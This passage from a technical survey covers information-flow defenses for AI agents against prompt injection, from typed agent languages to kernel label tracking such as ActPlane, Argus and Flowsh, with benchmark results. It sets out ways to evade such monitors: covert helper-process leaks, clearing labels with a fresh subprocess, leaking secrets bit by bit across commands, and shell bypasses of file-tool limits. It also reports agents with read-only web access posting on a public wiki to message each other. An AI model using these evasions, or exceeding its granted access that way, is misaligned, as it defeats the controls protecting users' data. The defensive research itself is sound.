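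The generated program can call `agent` too. For example, it might fetch a search result and put it into a new prompt, from which the model writes another program. That program must also have the type `BibIO`, so a hostile search result can influence it but can't give it more permissions. A program can require a stricter type for the code it requests, but not a looser one.

Zhou and colleagues proved that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call `agent`. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. The result is a normal program with the same visible behaviour, so the language's guarantee applies. The theorem covers the agent's loop and retries only if they are written in the same language, and it can't add a guarantee the language lacks.

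Haskell's compiler does not check ELBA's labels. It only ensures that the program can't bypass LIO, the existing library that ELBA gets them from. LIO keeps one label for the whole computation and raises it whenever the program reads something stricter. If a program downloads a web page and then tries to write to a place that requires trusted data, it will compile, but LIO will stop it at the write. An agent can keep its own label low by having a second agent read the page. This is similar to the dual-LLM pattern, except that ELBA lets the second agent use tools, subject to LIO's checks.

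Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models, and none of the attacks succeeded even with policies off. They therefore simulated a worst case in which every agent that read an injected instruction followed it. Of the 735 attacks on each model, 16% to 42% succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. Without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies on, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6, but ELBA took about three times as long. The two systems enforced different policies, so the gap in completed tasks isn't due only to ELBA's freedom to write new code.

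LACUNA applies the same idea to TACIT's wrapper. Normally the agent must write the function for `map` without seeing the contents. Zhao and colleagues let that function call a trusted local model, which reads the contents and writes further code at run time. The compiler checks that this code is pure too.

Checking a whole snippet before running it also prevents half-finished work. In one LACUNA example, the agent writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. LACUNA rejects the snippet, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have changed the balance before reaching the mistake.

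### Checking the order of steps in a plan

Types are good at restricting what a step may do, but less suited to rules about which steps must follow each other. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check such rules on a complete CaMeL plan before CaMeL runs it. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite set of states, with one for each tool call and branch. It marks any value as tainted if its source is untrusted or can't be known in advance. A program called a model checker then tests every path through these states against rules in temporal logic, such as

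AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

Here AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the plan sends a direct message. Another operator, AF, means "eventually, on every path". A security team can use it to require that an agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A monitor that must decide immediately can't enforce such a rule, but CaMeLoT has the whole plan, so it can reject a plan that leaves a ticket open. It then shows the planning model a path that breaks the rule and prompts it to repair the plan.

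Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in this form. On the 75 AgentDojo tasks where at least one system didn't fail, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed in 59 cases on whether to block the plan. Many of the disagreements arose because CaMeL can check at run time who may read a file, which CaMeLoT can't determine in advance. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in an incident-response test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The team deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't enforce, so the test shows what the logic can express, not how often real plans break such rules.

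CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on loops and branches and treats both outcomes as possible. It therefore rejects some safe plans, such as those in which the only path that breaks a rule could never run.

### Starting an ordinary process

A coding agent usually works on software that already exists. It has to install packages, run compilers and execute test suites, none of which are in the safe language. Suppose the agent's typed program runs `make test`. The compiler can check the call, but not the programs that `make` starts. The systems handle this differently:

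| System | If the agent's program tries to run `make test` |
|---|---|
| JFlow | The compiler relies on whatever a hand-written wrapper states about the call |
| TACIT | The command runs if `make` is on a list of allowed commands |
| LACUNA | Safe mode rejects the program; without safe mode, the command runs unchecked |
| ELBA | The compiler rejects the program unless the developer has added an operation for running commands |
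| CaMeLoT | The model checker treats the command as a single step and ignores what happens inside it |

ELBA and LACUNA's safe mode keep their guarantees by refusing to run other programs. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent that already writes Haskell doesn't need another interpreter for computation. That is true for sorting a bibliography, but an agent can't fix a bug in a Python project without running Python. If the developer adds an operation for running commands, the operation's type will show that the program may start a process, but not which files the process reads.

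TACIT is more permissive but offers weaker protection. Its library prevents code inside `map` from starting a process, so the agent can't pass a classified value to one directly. But a process started outside `map` can open customers.csv without going through the library, and TACIT returns the process's output as ordinary text, which the agent may read and post. A strict setting blocks file commands such as `cat`, but if `python` is allowed, a one-line Python program can print the same file.

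*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* acknowledges that its guarantee for outside processes is only as good as the list of allowed commands. It recommends allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. It lists `sbt`, Scala's build tool, among its examples of safe commands. But `sbt` runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files can make it run almost anything.

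TACIT's developers could close part of this gap by wrapping all process output as classified and cutting off the process's network access. The agent's model could then no longer read its own test results and would have to rely on the trusted local model to interpret them.

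## Can the operating system carry labels around opaque programs?

TACIT can't follow `make test` because the work happens in processes outside its compiler's reach. But no process, whatever language its code is in, can open a file, start another program or contact a server without a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel can therefore keep one label for each process and each file, and update them by three rules:

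- When a process reads something, its label becomes the join of its old label and the label of what it read.
- When a process writes to something, its label passes to what it wrote.
- When a process starts another, the new process inherits its label.

These rules work without any knowledge of the code. They assume that everything a process has read may affect everything it does afterwards, whereas the safe default for opaque programs assumes this of everything the program could have read. If a program on Ana's laptop prints the date without opening any of her files, the date is now labeled trusted and public.

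If report.py opens customers.csv, the kernel labels the whole process confidential and blocks the post, even if the total depends only on the prices. The agent can avoid this by moving the price calculation into a second script that never opens the customer file.

The kernel's designers have to find every channel between programs, though they don't have to understand the programs themselves. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) lists ways a compromised virus scanner on Linux could leak the files it scans. It could take over another process through the debugging interface, or leave data in `/tmp` for its own update program to send. It could also encode data in its choice of which ranges of a shared database file to lock, or in its name in the list of running processes. Labels only on file contents and network connections would miss these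 last two channels.

### Labels that rise automatically

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applied a simple version of this tracking to ordinary Linux. It has two integrity levels: high for system programs and their configuration, and low for most users' files and anything from the network. A file's path determines its level, which never changes. A high process that reads low data permanently drops to low, and a low process can't modify high files or send signals to high processes.

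At each request to the kernel, LOMAC checks whether to allow the operation, lets the kernel carry it out, and then lowers the process's level if necessary. Reads therefore go through, but LOMAC may refuse a later write, which can break programs. For example, a process that opens a high file and then reads a low one can no longer write to the high file, even though it already has that file open. Stony Brook University calls this problem *self-revocation* on its page about a later system, which refuses to open the low file instead, so that the program fails early enough to handle the error.

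LOMAC would stop a script written by a prompt-injected agent from changing system files. It would not protect most of the user's own files, because they are low-integrity, like the script.

Asbestos, a research operating system, also handles confidentiality and lets any program create new labels. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues (2005), in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, give each process two labels. The *send label* covers what has influenced the process so far, and the *receive label* limits what it will accept. In the basic case, process P can send a message to process Q if

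P's send label ⊑ Q's receive label.

When the message arrives, Q's send label automatically becomes

Q's send label ⊔ P's send label.

If the check fails, the kernel drops the message without telling P, because processes could use failure reports to signal to each other. Labels that rise automatically, as in Asbestos, are called *floating labels*.

### How a floating label leaks

*Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* (Krohn and Tromer, 2009) shows how two cooperating processes can leak a secret despite floating labels. Process p holds the secret bits 01, and process q is public and designed to stay public.

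1. q starts two public helpers, one for each bit, and sets its own copy of the secret to 00.
2. For each bit that is 0, p sends a message to the matching helper. The first helper gets a message, so its label rises to secret. The second gets nothing and stays public.
3. After an agreed time, any helper that has received nothing sends a 1 to q. The second helper does so, and q changes its second bit to 1.

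Now q has the secret, but q is still labelled public. The kernel labelled every message correctly, but the information was in the message that p did not send. The four-line program leaked in the same way, through an assignment that did not run.

With n helpers, p and q can leak n bits per round. Krohn and Tromer estimated the rate on Asbestos at kilobits per second, because creating helpers there takes little overhead. Efstathopoulos and colleagues had themselves described a one-bit version, in which a process with a secret silences one of two helpers that send regular signals to a third process. They considered such channels inherent in checking changeable labels at run time, and suggested limiting how freely programs can create processes.

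### Labels that change only on request

HiStar, another research operating system, and Flume, an extension to Linux, close this channel by making label changes explicit. In HiStar, a thread (a single line of execution in a program) has to raise its own label before reading a file with a stricter one, or the read fails. It can raise its label only up to a limit called its *clearance*. After raising it, the thread can't write to anything with a less strict label.

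A Flume label is a set of tags, such as one for Bob's private data. The usual policy lets any process add Bob's tag to its label and then read his data, but only a program with Bob's authority can remove the tag. The network has no tags, so a process that carries Bob's tag can't send anything out.

The helper trick fails because each helper must choose its label before any message arrives. A helper that adds the secret's tag can receive messages from p but can't write to q, and a helper that doesn't add it never receives p's messages. Either way, nothing the helper sends to q can depend on the secret. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a formal model of Flume's interface, including process creation and label changes. The proof does not cover the 30,000 lines of code that implement Flume, or leaks through the processor, memory and disk. Zeldovich and colleagues also had no solution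 for leaks through HiStar's response times.

| System | When a process's label changes | What gets refused |
|---|---|---|
| LOMAC | Automatically, after it reads low data | A later write to a high file |
| Asbestos | Automatically, when a message arrives | A message stricter than the receiver accepts |
| HiStar | When a thread asks, up to its clearance | A read of anything stricter than the thread's label, or a write to anything less strict |
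| Flume | When the process asks, if it has permission for the tag | A message to a process that lacks one of the sender's secrecy tags |

HiStar's virus scanner is a good model for running an agent's script. The scanner, ClamAV, has over 40,000 lines of code, too many to audit easily. A 110-line wrapper starts it with a new label and a private `/tmp` directory. The scanner and any program it starts can read the user's files but can't modify them, use the network or pass anything to the scanner's update program. Only the wrapper can remove the label from the result and show it to the user. Scanning 100 MB took 18.7 seconds with or without the wrapper, the same as on Linux.

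An existing program isn't written to request a stricter label, so the wrapper has to set one. For generated code, this means somebody must guess what the script will read. A wrong guess is still safe, because the script can't open the customer file if its label is too low and can't post if its label is too high. The agent can then try again with a different label or split the script in two. Floating labels avoid the guesswork, which makes them attractive for agents despite the leak.

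### ActPlane's rules

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) gives coding agents on ordinary Linux a form of floating labels. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The team first studied the instruction files that 64 software projects keep for agents. Of the 1,361 rules they found, an operating system could enforce 607, because these concerned commands, files, connections or the order of events. A typical example is "Run the tests before committing."

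An ActPlane rule has a source, a target operation, an effect and a reason to show the agent, and may have a condition on what happened earlier. A rule for Ana's customer file could look like this:

```
source CUSTOMERS = file "/data/customers.csv"
rule keep-customers-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if CUSTOMERS
  because "Customer data must stay on this machine."
```

When report.py reads the file, its process gets the label `CUSTOMERS`, and the kernel refuses its next attempt to connect. Any program that report.py starts afterwards gets the label too. Only the `block` effect prevents the connection, because `kill` ends the process after the operation has happened and `notify` just sends a message. An ordering condition can forbid `git commit` unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code.

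In the kernel, each label is one bit of a 64-bit number, and the join of two labels is a bitwise OR. If `CUSTOMERS` is 01 and a label for web content is 10, a process that has read both kinds of data has 11. ActPlane attaches small programs called *hooks* to the kernel's fork, exec, read, write and connect operations, and these copy the bits between processes, files and network endpoints. Sixty-four bits are enough for a typical project's rules, but too few to give every file on a laptop its own bit.

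The agent writes many of the rules itself, since it knows which command runs the project's tests. To stop it from weakening rules set by someone else, ActPlane puts each process and its descendants in a *domain*. A domain inherits every rule of its parent and can add more, but can't remove or relax an inherited one. A checker in the kernel also rejects subtler changes, such as a new label that would trigger an exception in an inherited rule. Rules loaded before the agent starts therefore still hold if an attacker takes over the agent, but rules the agent adds later only help if it is trying to comply.

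Zheng and colleagues state as an invariant that if an object has a label, data from that label's source may have reached it. A security guarantee needs the converse, that anything the data may have reached has the label. The converse can hold only for channels with hooks. The published list of hooks has none for System V shared memory, one of the channels in HiStar's virus-scanner example. The helper trick should also work, because ActPlane raises labels automatically. A script could start its helpers before it opens customers.csv, and any that received no data from it afterward could still use the network. The team excludes side channels from its threat model.

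### How much the kernel tracking contributes

The main test used 38 of the 607 rules, taken from 15 projects. For each rule, an agent wrote five sequences of actions, for a total of 190. Two complied with the rule, and three broke it directly, through a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. After replaying each sequence, the team let a tested agent continue for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome. The outcome of a compliant sequence counted as correct if the system left it alone, and that of a sequence that broke the rule counted as correct only if the system intervened and the agent then tried to comply.

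| System | Correct outcomes (%) | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant runs disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against tool calls | 45.3 | 38 | 28 |
| Language model that screens tool calls | 48.4 | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9 | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7 | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8 | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane beat FIDES by 26.9 percentage points. A version with the same kernel tracking that returns only a generic refusal beat FIDES by 4.8 points, so the other 22.1 points came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and what to do about it.

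The split is almost the opposite for detection, where kernel tracking accounts for nearly all of the gain. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without, while the three tool-level systems detected 34% to 40% and caught almost none of the violations hidden inside harmless-looking files. Explanations matter after a violation is detected. With them, 97.7% of detections led the agent to comply, compared with 31.4% without them.

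Detection is the more relevant measure for an attacker's script, because malicious code can't be expected to correct itself. The 53.7% therefore understates what the tracking offers for security, since it counts as failures 59 violations that the kernel detected. But detecting a violation doesn't always stop it. Of the rule clauses written for all 607 policies, 66% only notified the agent, 29% blocked the operation and 5% killed the process. The large share of clauses that only notify may also explain why ActPlane disturbed 18 compliant runs with explanations and one without, because an overly broad rule of this kind has no effect if the agent doesn't receive the message.

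Badly written rules caused most of the missed violations. When the team showed the rule-writing agent what it had missed and let it revise each rule once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 failures correctly. The team tested the revised rules on the same sequences, so new violations would probably be harder to catch. The test also provides little evidence about protecting secrets, because only 95 of the 607 policies track data from particular files, and many of the rest concern which commands the agent runs and in what order.

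A second benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, is closer to a security test, with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempt an agent into harmful actions. Before each run, a separate agent wrote rules from the task's description. Without ActPlane, the tested agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In some of the 28 it missed, the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file. In others, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane had no hooks.

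Tracking adds little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

### Clearing labels with a fresh subprocess

ActPlane never removes labels from a process, so a long session can end up with all of them. The agent's own process is especially likely to collect labels because it reads the output of every command. After it reads what report.py printed, it has the `CUSTOMERS` label too, and so does every command it starts later. If the agent's model runs on a remote server, the rule above would then block the agent from reaching it unless Ana makes an exception for that server.

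The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is to start a fresh subprocess, which "clears inherited labels". Whether that is safe depends on what the new process receives. Suppose that the agent has read the confidential total, 1,200, and starts a new process with the command

`curl "https://example.org/?total=1200"`

The new process never opens customers.csv, but its command line contains the secret. If its labels start out empty, the connection goes through. A parent process can also pass data through environment variables and files it has left open.

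The paper also says that nobody can clear labels from inherited safety rules. If the remedy respects this, Ana's rule holds as long as she loaded it before the agent started, but over-tainting from that rule remains. The remedy then clears only labels from rules that the agent wrote for itself, and those rules never guaranteed protection against an attacker. If a fresh subprocess could clear Ana's label too, a script could evade her rule by starting one. Zheng and colleagues did not test the remedy, because the tasks in their dataset were too short for over-tainting to arise.

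A safer way to get a clean process is for a parent that was never labelled to start it, with a command that doesn't depend on labelled data. HiStar's wrapper could do this for an agent's scripts. The guarantee holds because no label has to be cleared, but an agent that has read the customer file can't choose the command.

### Argus: permissions from the user's request

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) objects that hostile text can influence the rules an ActPlane agent writes for itself. The paper's system, Argus, derives its permissions from the user's request. A language model lists the files and servers that the request names and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any entry that does not appear word for word in the request, so a web page can't add one. The agent may also work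 in its current folder and contact servers on an approved list, such as Python's package registry.

Argus uses eBPF to hold risky operations in the kernel while it looks for a permission that allows them. Risky operations include sending data over the network, changing files outside the agent's folder and deleting files that existed before the session. If no permission matches, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the task. Unless that model approves with at least 70% confidence, Argus kills the process responsible and lets the agent continue. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

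Argus has only one label, for data from sensitive files such as those containing passwords and access keys. The label spreads through files, pipes and child processes and lasts for the whole session. Once the agent reads a key, every later command has the label, much as FIDES's context label covers every later request from the model.

A labelled process can send data freely only to servers that the user named. For a server on the approved list, the second model decides whether the process may send the data, but Kashyap and colleagues don't assume that its judgements are correct. As labels accumulate, more decisions depend on that model, and a wrong approval can leak a secret. The user's request can also permit too much. If Ana asks for a summary to be sent to example.org, Argus lets a script send the whole customer file there.

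The team tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, with an agent that ran real shell commands. They ran each attack five times and counted it as stopped only if it failed every time, whether Argus blocked it or the model ignored it.

| Model | Attacks stopped without Argus (%) | Attacks stopped with Argus (%) | False alarms on harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
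| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2 | 63.1 | 27.9 |

On average, Argus stopped 74.1% of attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.7 percentage points. It did well when an attack ran an unusual command or sent a password to a strange server. It did worse when the attack arrived in a web page, a local file or search results and used the same kinds of file reads and web requests as the task itself. Only 20% to 46.7% of these attempts failed on the three models other than Opus.

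CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the same attacks with GPT-5.1 and completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 98.2% for Argus. On AgentDojo, where every tool has a known effect, CaMeL had stopped nearly all attacks.

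## Can a shell judge a command by its effects?

Argus has to judge each risky operation while the program waits, and if it wrongly allows a deletion, the file is gone. An alternative for file changes is *staging*, where the system keeps a command's changes separate from the real files until it has checked them. A shell that stages changes can run `make test` and then look at what changed, instead of having to predict what the command will do.

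Checks on the text of a command have often failed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the agent used the shell to get around limits on its built-in file tools, for example by reading a forbidden file with `cat`. In 52, a filter on the text of commands failed. A filter meant to prevent deletion has to block `rm`, `unlink`, Python's `os.remove` and every other way to delete a file.

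Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, combines staging with labels. It tracks what a command reads, and checks what the command changes or sends.

### One command, from start to finish

Suppose Ana's agent asks Flowsh to run `python report.py`. Flowsh starts a fresh sandbox for the command. The script can use the programs and files on Ana's laptop, but it has no direct network connection and can't communicate with programs outside the sandbox. Its only channels to the outside are files and a network proxy, and Flowsh monitors both.

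Flowsh uses eBPF, as ActPlane does, to record every file opened by report.py or any program it starts. The monitor identifies a file by its number in the filesystem rather than its name, so giving customers.csv a second name does not hide it. The monitor also records when a program lists a folder or creates, renames or deletes a file, because the outcome can reveal whether a file exists.

Network traffic goes through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and identifies each site the command connects to. Flowsh counts each of these sites as an input, since its reply could influence everything the command does next.

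Flowsh keeps one label for the command and all the programs it starts:

label = (agent's context label) ⊔ (label on the arguments) ⊔ (join of the labels on all files opened) ⊔ (join of the labels on all sites contacted).

The formula's term for arguments applies only if the agent puts stored variables into the command, as a FIDES agent might. The formula is close to FIDES's transfer rule, but the monitors record what the command reads as it runs, so nobody has to list that in advance.

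Flowsh uses a Linux feature called OverlayFS to put report.py's file changes in a separate layer. The script sees its own changes, while every other program still sees the original files. When the command ends, Flowsh checks the command's label against the policy for each changed file. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a command with a trusted label could change any file. A command with an untrusted label could change only files in the project and temporary folders, and not those that run code later, such as Git hooks.

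If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them all to the real files. If it forbids even one, Flowsh prompts the user to accept or reject the whole set, because applying only the permitted changes could leave the files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and update its path in a protected configuration file. If Flowsh applied only the rename, the configuration file would still contain the old path.

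### Requests have to be checked first

Flowsh can discard a staged file, but it can't take back a request that a server has received, so the proxy checks each request before forwarding it. It first pauses the command and collects any records the file monitor has not yet delivered, so that the check includes files the script has just opened. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy returns an error and the command continues running.

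The check covers requests that only fetch a page, because a web address can contain a secret. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which agents at OpenAI had read-only web access but still managed to post on a public wiki, where they exchanged messages.

After the command ends, Flowsh gives the agent an approval number for each blocked combination of label and destination. If the agent attaches the number to its next command, Flowsh prompts the user for approval. If the user approves, data with that label can go to that destination while that command runs. The approval isn't tied to a particular message, though. If Ana approves a retry so that report.py can post its total, the script could use the approval to post the whole customer file.

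Because of the difference in timing, the order of steps matters for requests but not for files. If a script posts a price list and then opens customers.csv, the post goes through. If it instead saves the price list to a file and then opens customers.csv, the file gets the confidential label, because Flowsh labels every changed file with the command's final label.

### report.py with and without a web page

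The outcome for report.py depends on what the agent read earlier. As before, everyone may read prices.csv, only Ana, Ben and Cho may read customers.csv, and both files are trusted. Python's own files are inputs too, so assume Ana has labelled them trusted and public.

Kim and colleagues used the either-or rule from FIDES. A command may contact a site if the command's label is trusted or if the site is allowed to read everything the command has read.

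| Step in report.py | Label if the agent has read only Ana's request | Label if the agent has also read a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (T, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| Open prices.csv | (T, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| Open customers.csv | (T, {Ana, Ben, Cho}) | (U, {Ana, Ben, Cho}) |
| Post the total | Proxy forwards it | Proxy blocks it |
| End | (U, {Ana, Ben, Cho}) | (U, {Ana, Ben, Cho}) |

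In the middle column, the customers' total reaches a public site. The rule permits this because no untrusted text could have caused it, so the mistake was Ana's or her agent's. The site's label then joins the command's label, and the proxy would block a second post. An administrator who also wants protection against mistakes can delete the exception for trusted commands, but this requires more approvals. Flowsh would then block the post in both columns, even for the harmless version of the script.

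Flowsh is still less strict than some earlier systems. Flume prevents a process from reading a confidential file while it has a public network connection open, even if the process never uses the connection again. Flowsh allows the read and then checks whether the command tries to send anything.

### Labels that stay with files

Flowsh stores each file's label in the filesystem, next to the file's other attributes, so the label persists across sessions and restarts. The agent's commands can't forge a label, because Flowsh removes any label they write and adds its own. When a command changes an existing file, the file's new label is the join of its old label and the command's label.

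When an agent saves a function after reading a hostile web page, the file is labeled untrusted, so any command that opens it in a later session becomes untrusted too. Labels also handle the case where an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with sensitive data and uploads it again, because the overwrite changes the file's label.

Agents also write files without using the shell. The software around a model often saves a long tool result to a file to keep it out of the context, and the result would then lose its FIDES label. Flowsh includes a library that lets such software read and write the same labels.

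Ordinary programs are not written to handle the labels. If Ana copies customers.csv with the standard `cp` command outside Flowsh, the copy normally has no label, because `cp` does not copy such attributes without an extra option. Flowsh then uses a default label. In the tests, this label was untrusted and readable only by the user, which is safe but could block a lot of work. If Ana changed the default to "trusted and public" to avoid the interruptions, an agent could send the copy anywhere.

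### When the monitor misses something

A busy command can open files faster than Flowsh can process the records. When the record buffer is three-quarters full, Flowsh pauses the command until it has caught up. If Flowsh still loses a record, it gives the command the strictest label, untrusted and readable only by the user. The command then can't send anything to anyone else or change a protected file without approval, so the lost record interrupts the user instead of leaking a secret.

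That only works if Flowsh can detect that it has lost records, and an unmonitored channel produces no records in the first place. Kim and colleagues therefore closed the channels they don't monitor. A command can't reach other programs on the machine, and the proxy accepts only TCP connections, so protocols that run over UDP don't work. Flowsh also ends every process when its command ends, since a process left running could carry data into the next command.

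Using a single label per command also stops helper processes from leaking secrets, which they can do in Asbestos. The helpers share a label with the process that read the secret, so none of them stays public.

Flowsh does not guarantee noninterference, however, because the four-line program can still leak the secret if an agent spreads it over several commands and uses files as the variables. One command reads the secret bit and changes the file `tmp` only if the bit is 1. Another changes `out` only if `tmp` is unchanged. A third posts `out`. A command that doesn't change a file doesn't change its label either, so `out` is labeled public whether the bit is 0 or 1. The agent's context must also stay public throughout, which is possible if the agent stores each command's output in a variable without reading it. An attacker who controls the agent could get about one bit per command this way,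 so a short password would take only a few dozen commands.

### Approvals and completed tasks

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office tasks, such as sorting GitHub issues, planning a week from chat messages, and comparing a private project with published work. They built 19 attacks on the tasks that involve untrusted data. Eleven try to overwrite a file that runs code later, and eight try to send confidential data to the attacker. The team also used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which has no attacks. They ran everything three times with GPT-6.2 Sol.

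Once injected text reached the model, the simulated attacker chose all of the model's output, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injections.

Four alternatives served as comparisons. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard sandbox combines settings from Claude Code, so it protects some configuration files and limits network access to common development sites. The strict sandbox allows no file changes and no network access except to package repositories. Naive IFC tracks the agent's context and gives everything the shell returns the safe default used for opaque programs.

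Each system ran once with an approver and once without. The approver was a program that always refused actions the attack had influenced and approved all others. A system had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. For the lax sandbox, the standard sandbox and naive IFC, that meant every shell command. Without an approver, Flowsh and naive IFC blocked any action they couldn't guarantee was safe, and the sandboxes allowed whatever their settings permitted.

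| Office tasks | Completed with approver (%) | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approver (%) | Attacks that succeeded without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1 | 6.7 | 94.1 | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 0 of 39 |
| Naive IFC | 60.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2 | 1.2 | 58.8 | 0 of 40 |

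| Terminal-Bench | Completed with approver (%) | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 77.5 | 9.7 | 77.9 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.4 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| Strict sandbox | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Naive IFC | 67.8 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Flowsh | 67.8 | 0.4 | 61.8 |

The value of knowing which files and sites a command used is clearest in the comparison with naive IFC. On Terminal-Bench without an approver, that knowledge nearly tripled the completion rate. With an approver, Flowsh and naive IFC completed the same number of tasks, but naive IFC needed more than 20 times as many approvals. Of Flowsh's 181 completed runs, 152 needed no approvals.

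Terminal-Bench is an easy case for IFC because the team labelled its task files trusted and public, which left few secrets to protect. On the office tasks, Flowsh's advantage over naive IFC was much smaller, with 1.2 approvals against 1.8. Its larger advantage over the lax sandbox, which needed 6.7, is partly due to a weak baseline, since that sandbox requires approval for every command, even one that only lists a folder.

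In 39 of the 45 runs in which the injected text reached the model, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack itself. With the lax sandbox, the approver had to answer about four requests before an attack was stopped.

Without an approver, the standard sandbox completed 76.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% for Flowsh. The sandbox let through one of the 19 attacks, which overwrote a settings file in all three runs. A company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack might reasonably prefer the sandbox, although an attacker who knew its list of allowed sites would probably do better than these attacks did.

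### Where the remaining blocks fall

When Flowsh ran without an approver, most of its losses came from one kind of office task. The table groups the runs by the labels on the data each task needs.

| Data the task needs | Completed without approver |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 6 of 27 |

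An agent that handles only one kind of risky data, either private or untrusted, can therefore work without the approver. If all the data is public, the agent has nothing to leak, and if all of it is trusted, no attacker can steer the agent. Approval may be needed when a task requires both a private document and a web page, as more than half of the runs did. Flowsh completed 21 of those 27 runs with the approver's help, averaging about 2.5 approvals each.

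The result for trusted and confidential data depends on the either-or rule. If the administrator deleted the exception for trusted commands, some of those 15 runs might also need approval.

Some failures had nothing to do with labels. In 21 Terminal-Bench runs, the task needed a server or virtual machine to keep running after the command that started it finished, but Flowsh had ended the process. These runs account for most of the gap between Flowsh and the lax sandbox when both had an approver. In the six office runs that failed despite the approver, the agent skipped a necessary step. In some of them, it never opened a link from an untrusted GitHub issue, although it could have asked to.

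Flowsh also slows the agent down. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox, mostly because Flowsh processes the file records and looks up the labels. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that preparing each sandbox in advance would reduce the delay.

### Four assumptions behind the zero

The result of 0 successful attacks in 40 did not depend on an approver, but the 88.2% completion rate did. Real people are less reliable than that approver. Fewer prompts should help, and Flowsh can show which files a command would change and which site it would contact. Nobody has yet tested whether that information helps people make better decisions.

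The team's settings also treated package repositories as trusted. Suppose Ana asks for a popular package that an attacker has tampered with. The agent has read nothing untrusted, so the command that installs the package has a trusted label. Under the either-or rule, the attacker's code may then change any file and send a confidential file to any site. The proxy would block a second confidential request, but the first could already have leaked the file.

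Such attacks are not rare. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 JavaScript packages from the widely used TanStack project in six minutes on May 11, 2026. In July, Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of the JavaScript packages for the AsyncAPI specification, which are also widely used. Ana could label package repositories untrusted instead. Most programming work would then start from an untrusted label, and any command that used both a new package and a private file would need her approval to contact a public site.

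Flowsh gives each website a single label, which is too crude for a site like GitHub, where the same address serves a company's private code and issues written by strangers. A "trusted" label would let a stranger's issue steer the agent, while an "untrusted" one would treat the company's own code as hostile. Kim and colleagues suggest looking at the password or access key that a request uses, because it determines what private data the reply could contain and what the request could change. A site that records the source of each page could also send a label with it.

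Finally, somebody has to label the files, and on Ana's laptop that would be Ana. For each office task, the researchers set by hand who could read the relevant folders, for example allowing the research group to read a draft paper.

### Staging without labels

Like Flowsh, Tether, from Sistla and colleagues, runs commands speculatively and keeps their effects only if its policy allows them.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages all of an agent's changes until the user commits them, usually at the end of a session. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS can't undo a read, so it asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file. If a package's build script tries to open Ana's SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers), YoloFS pauses the script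 and shows Ana the file's path, which she wouldn't have seen in a prompt to approve the build command.

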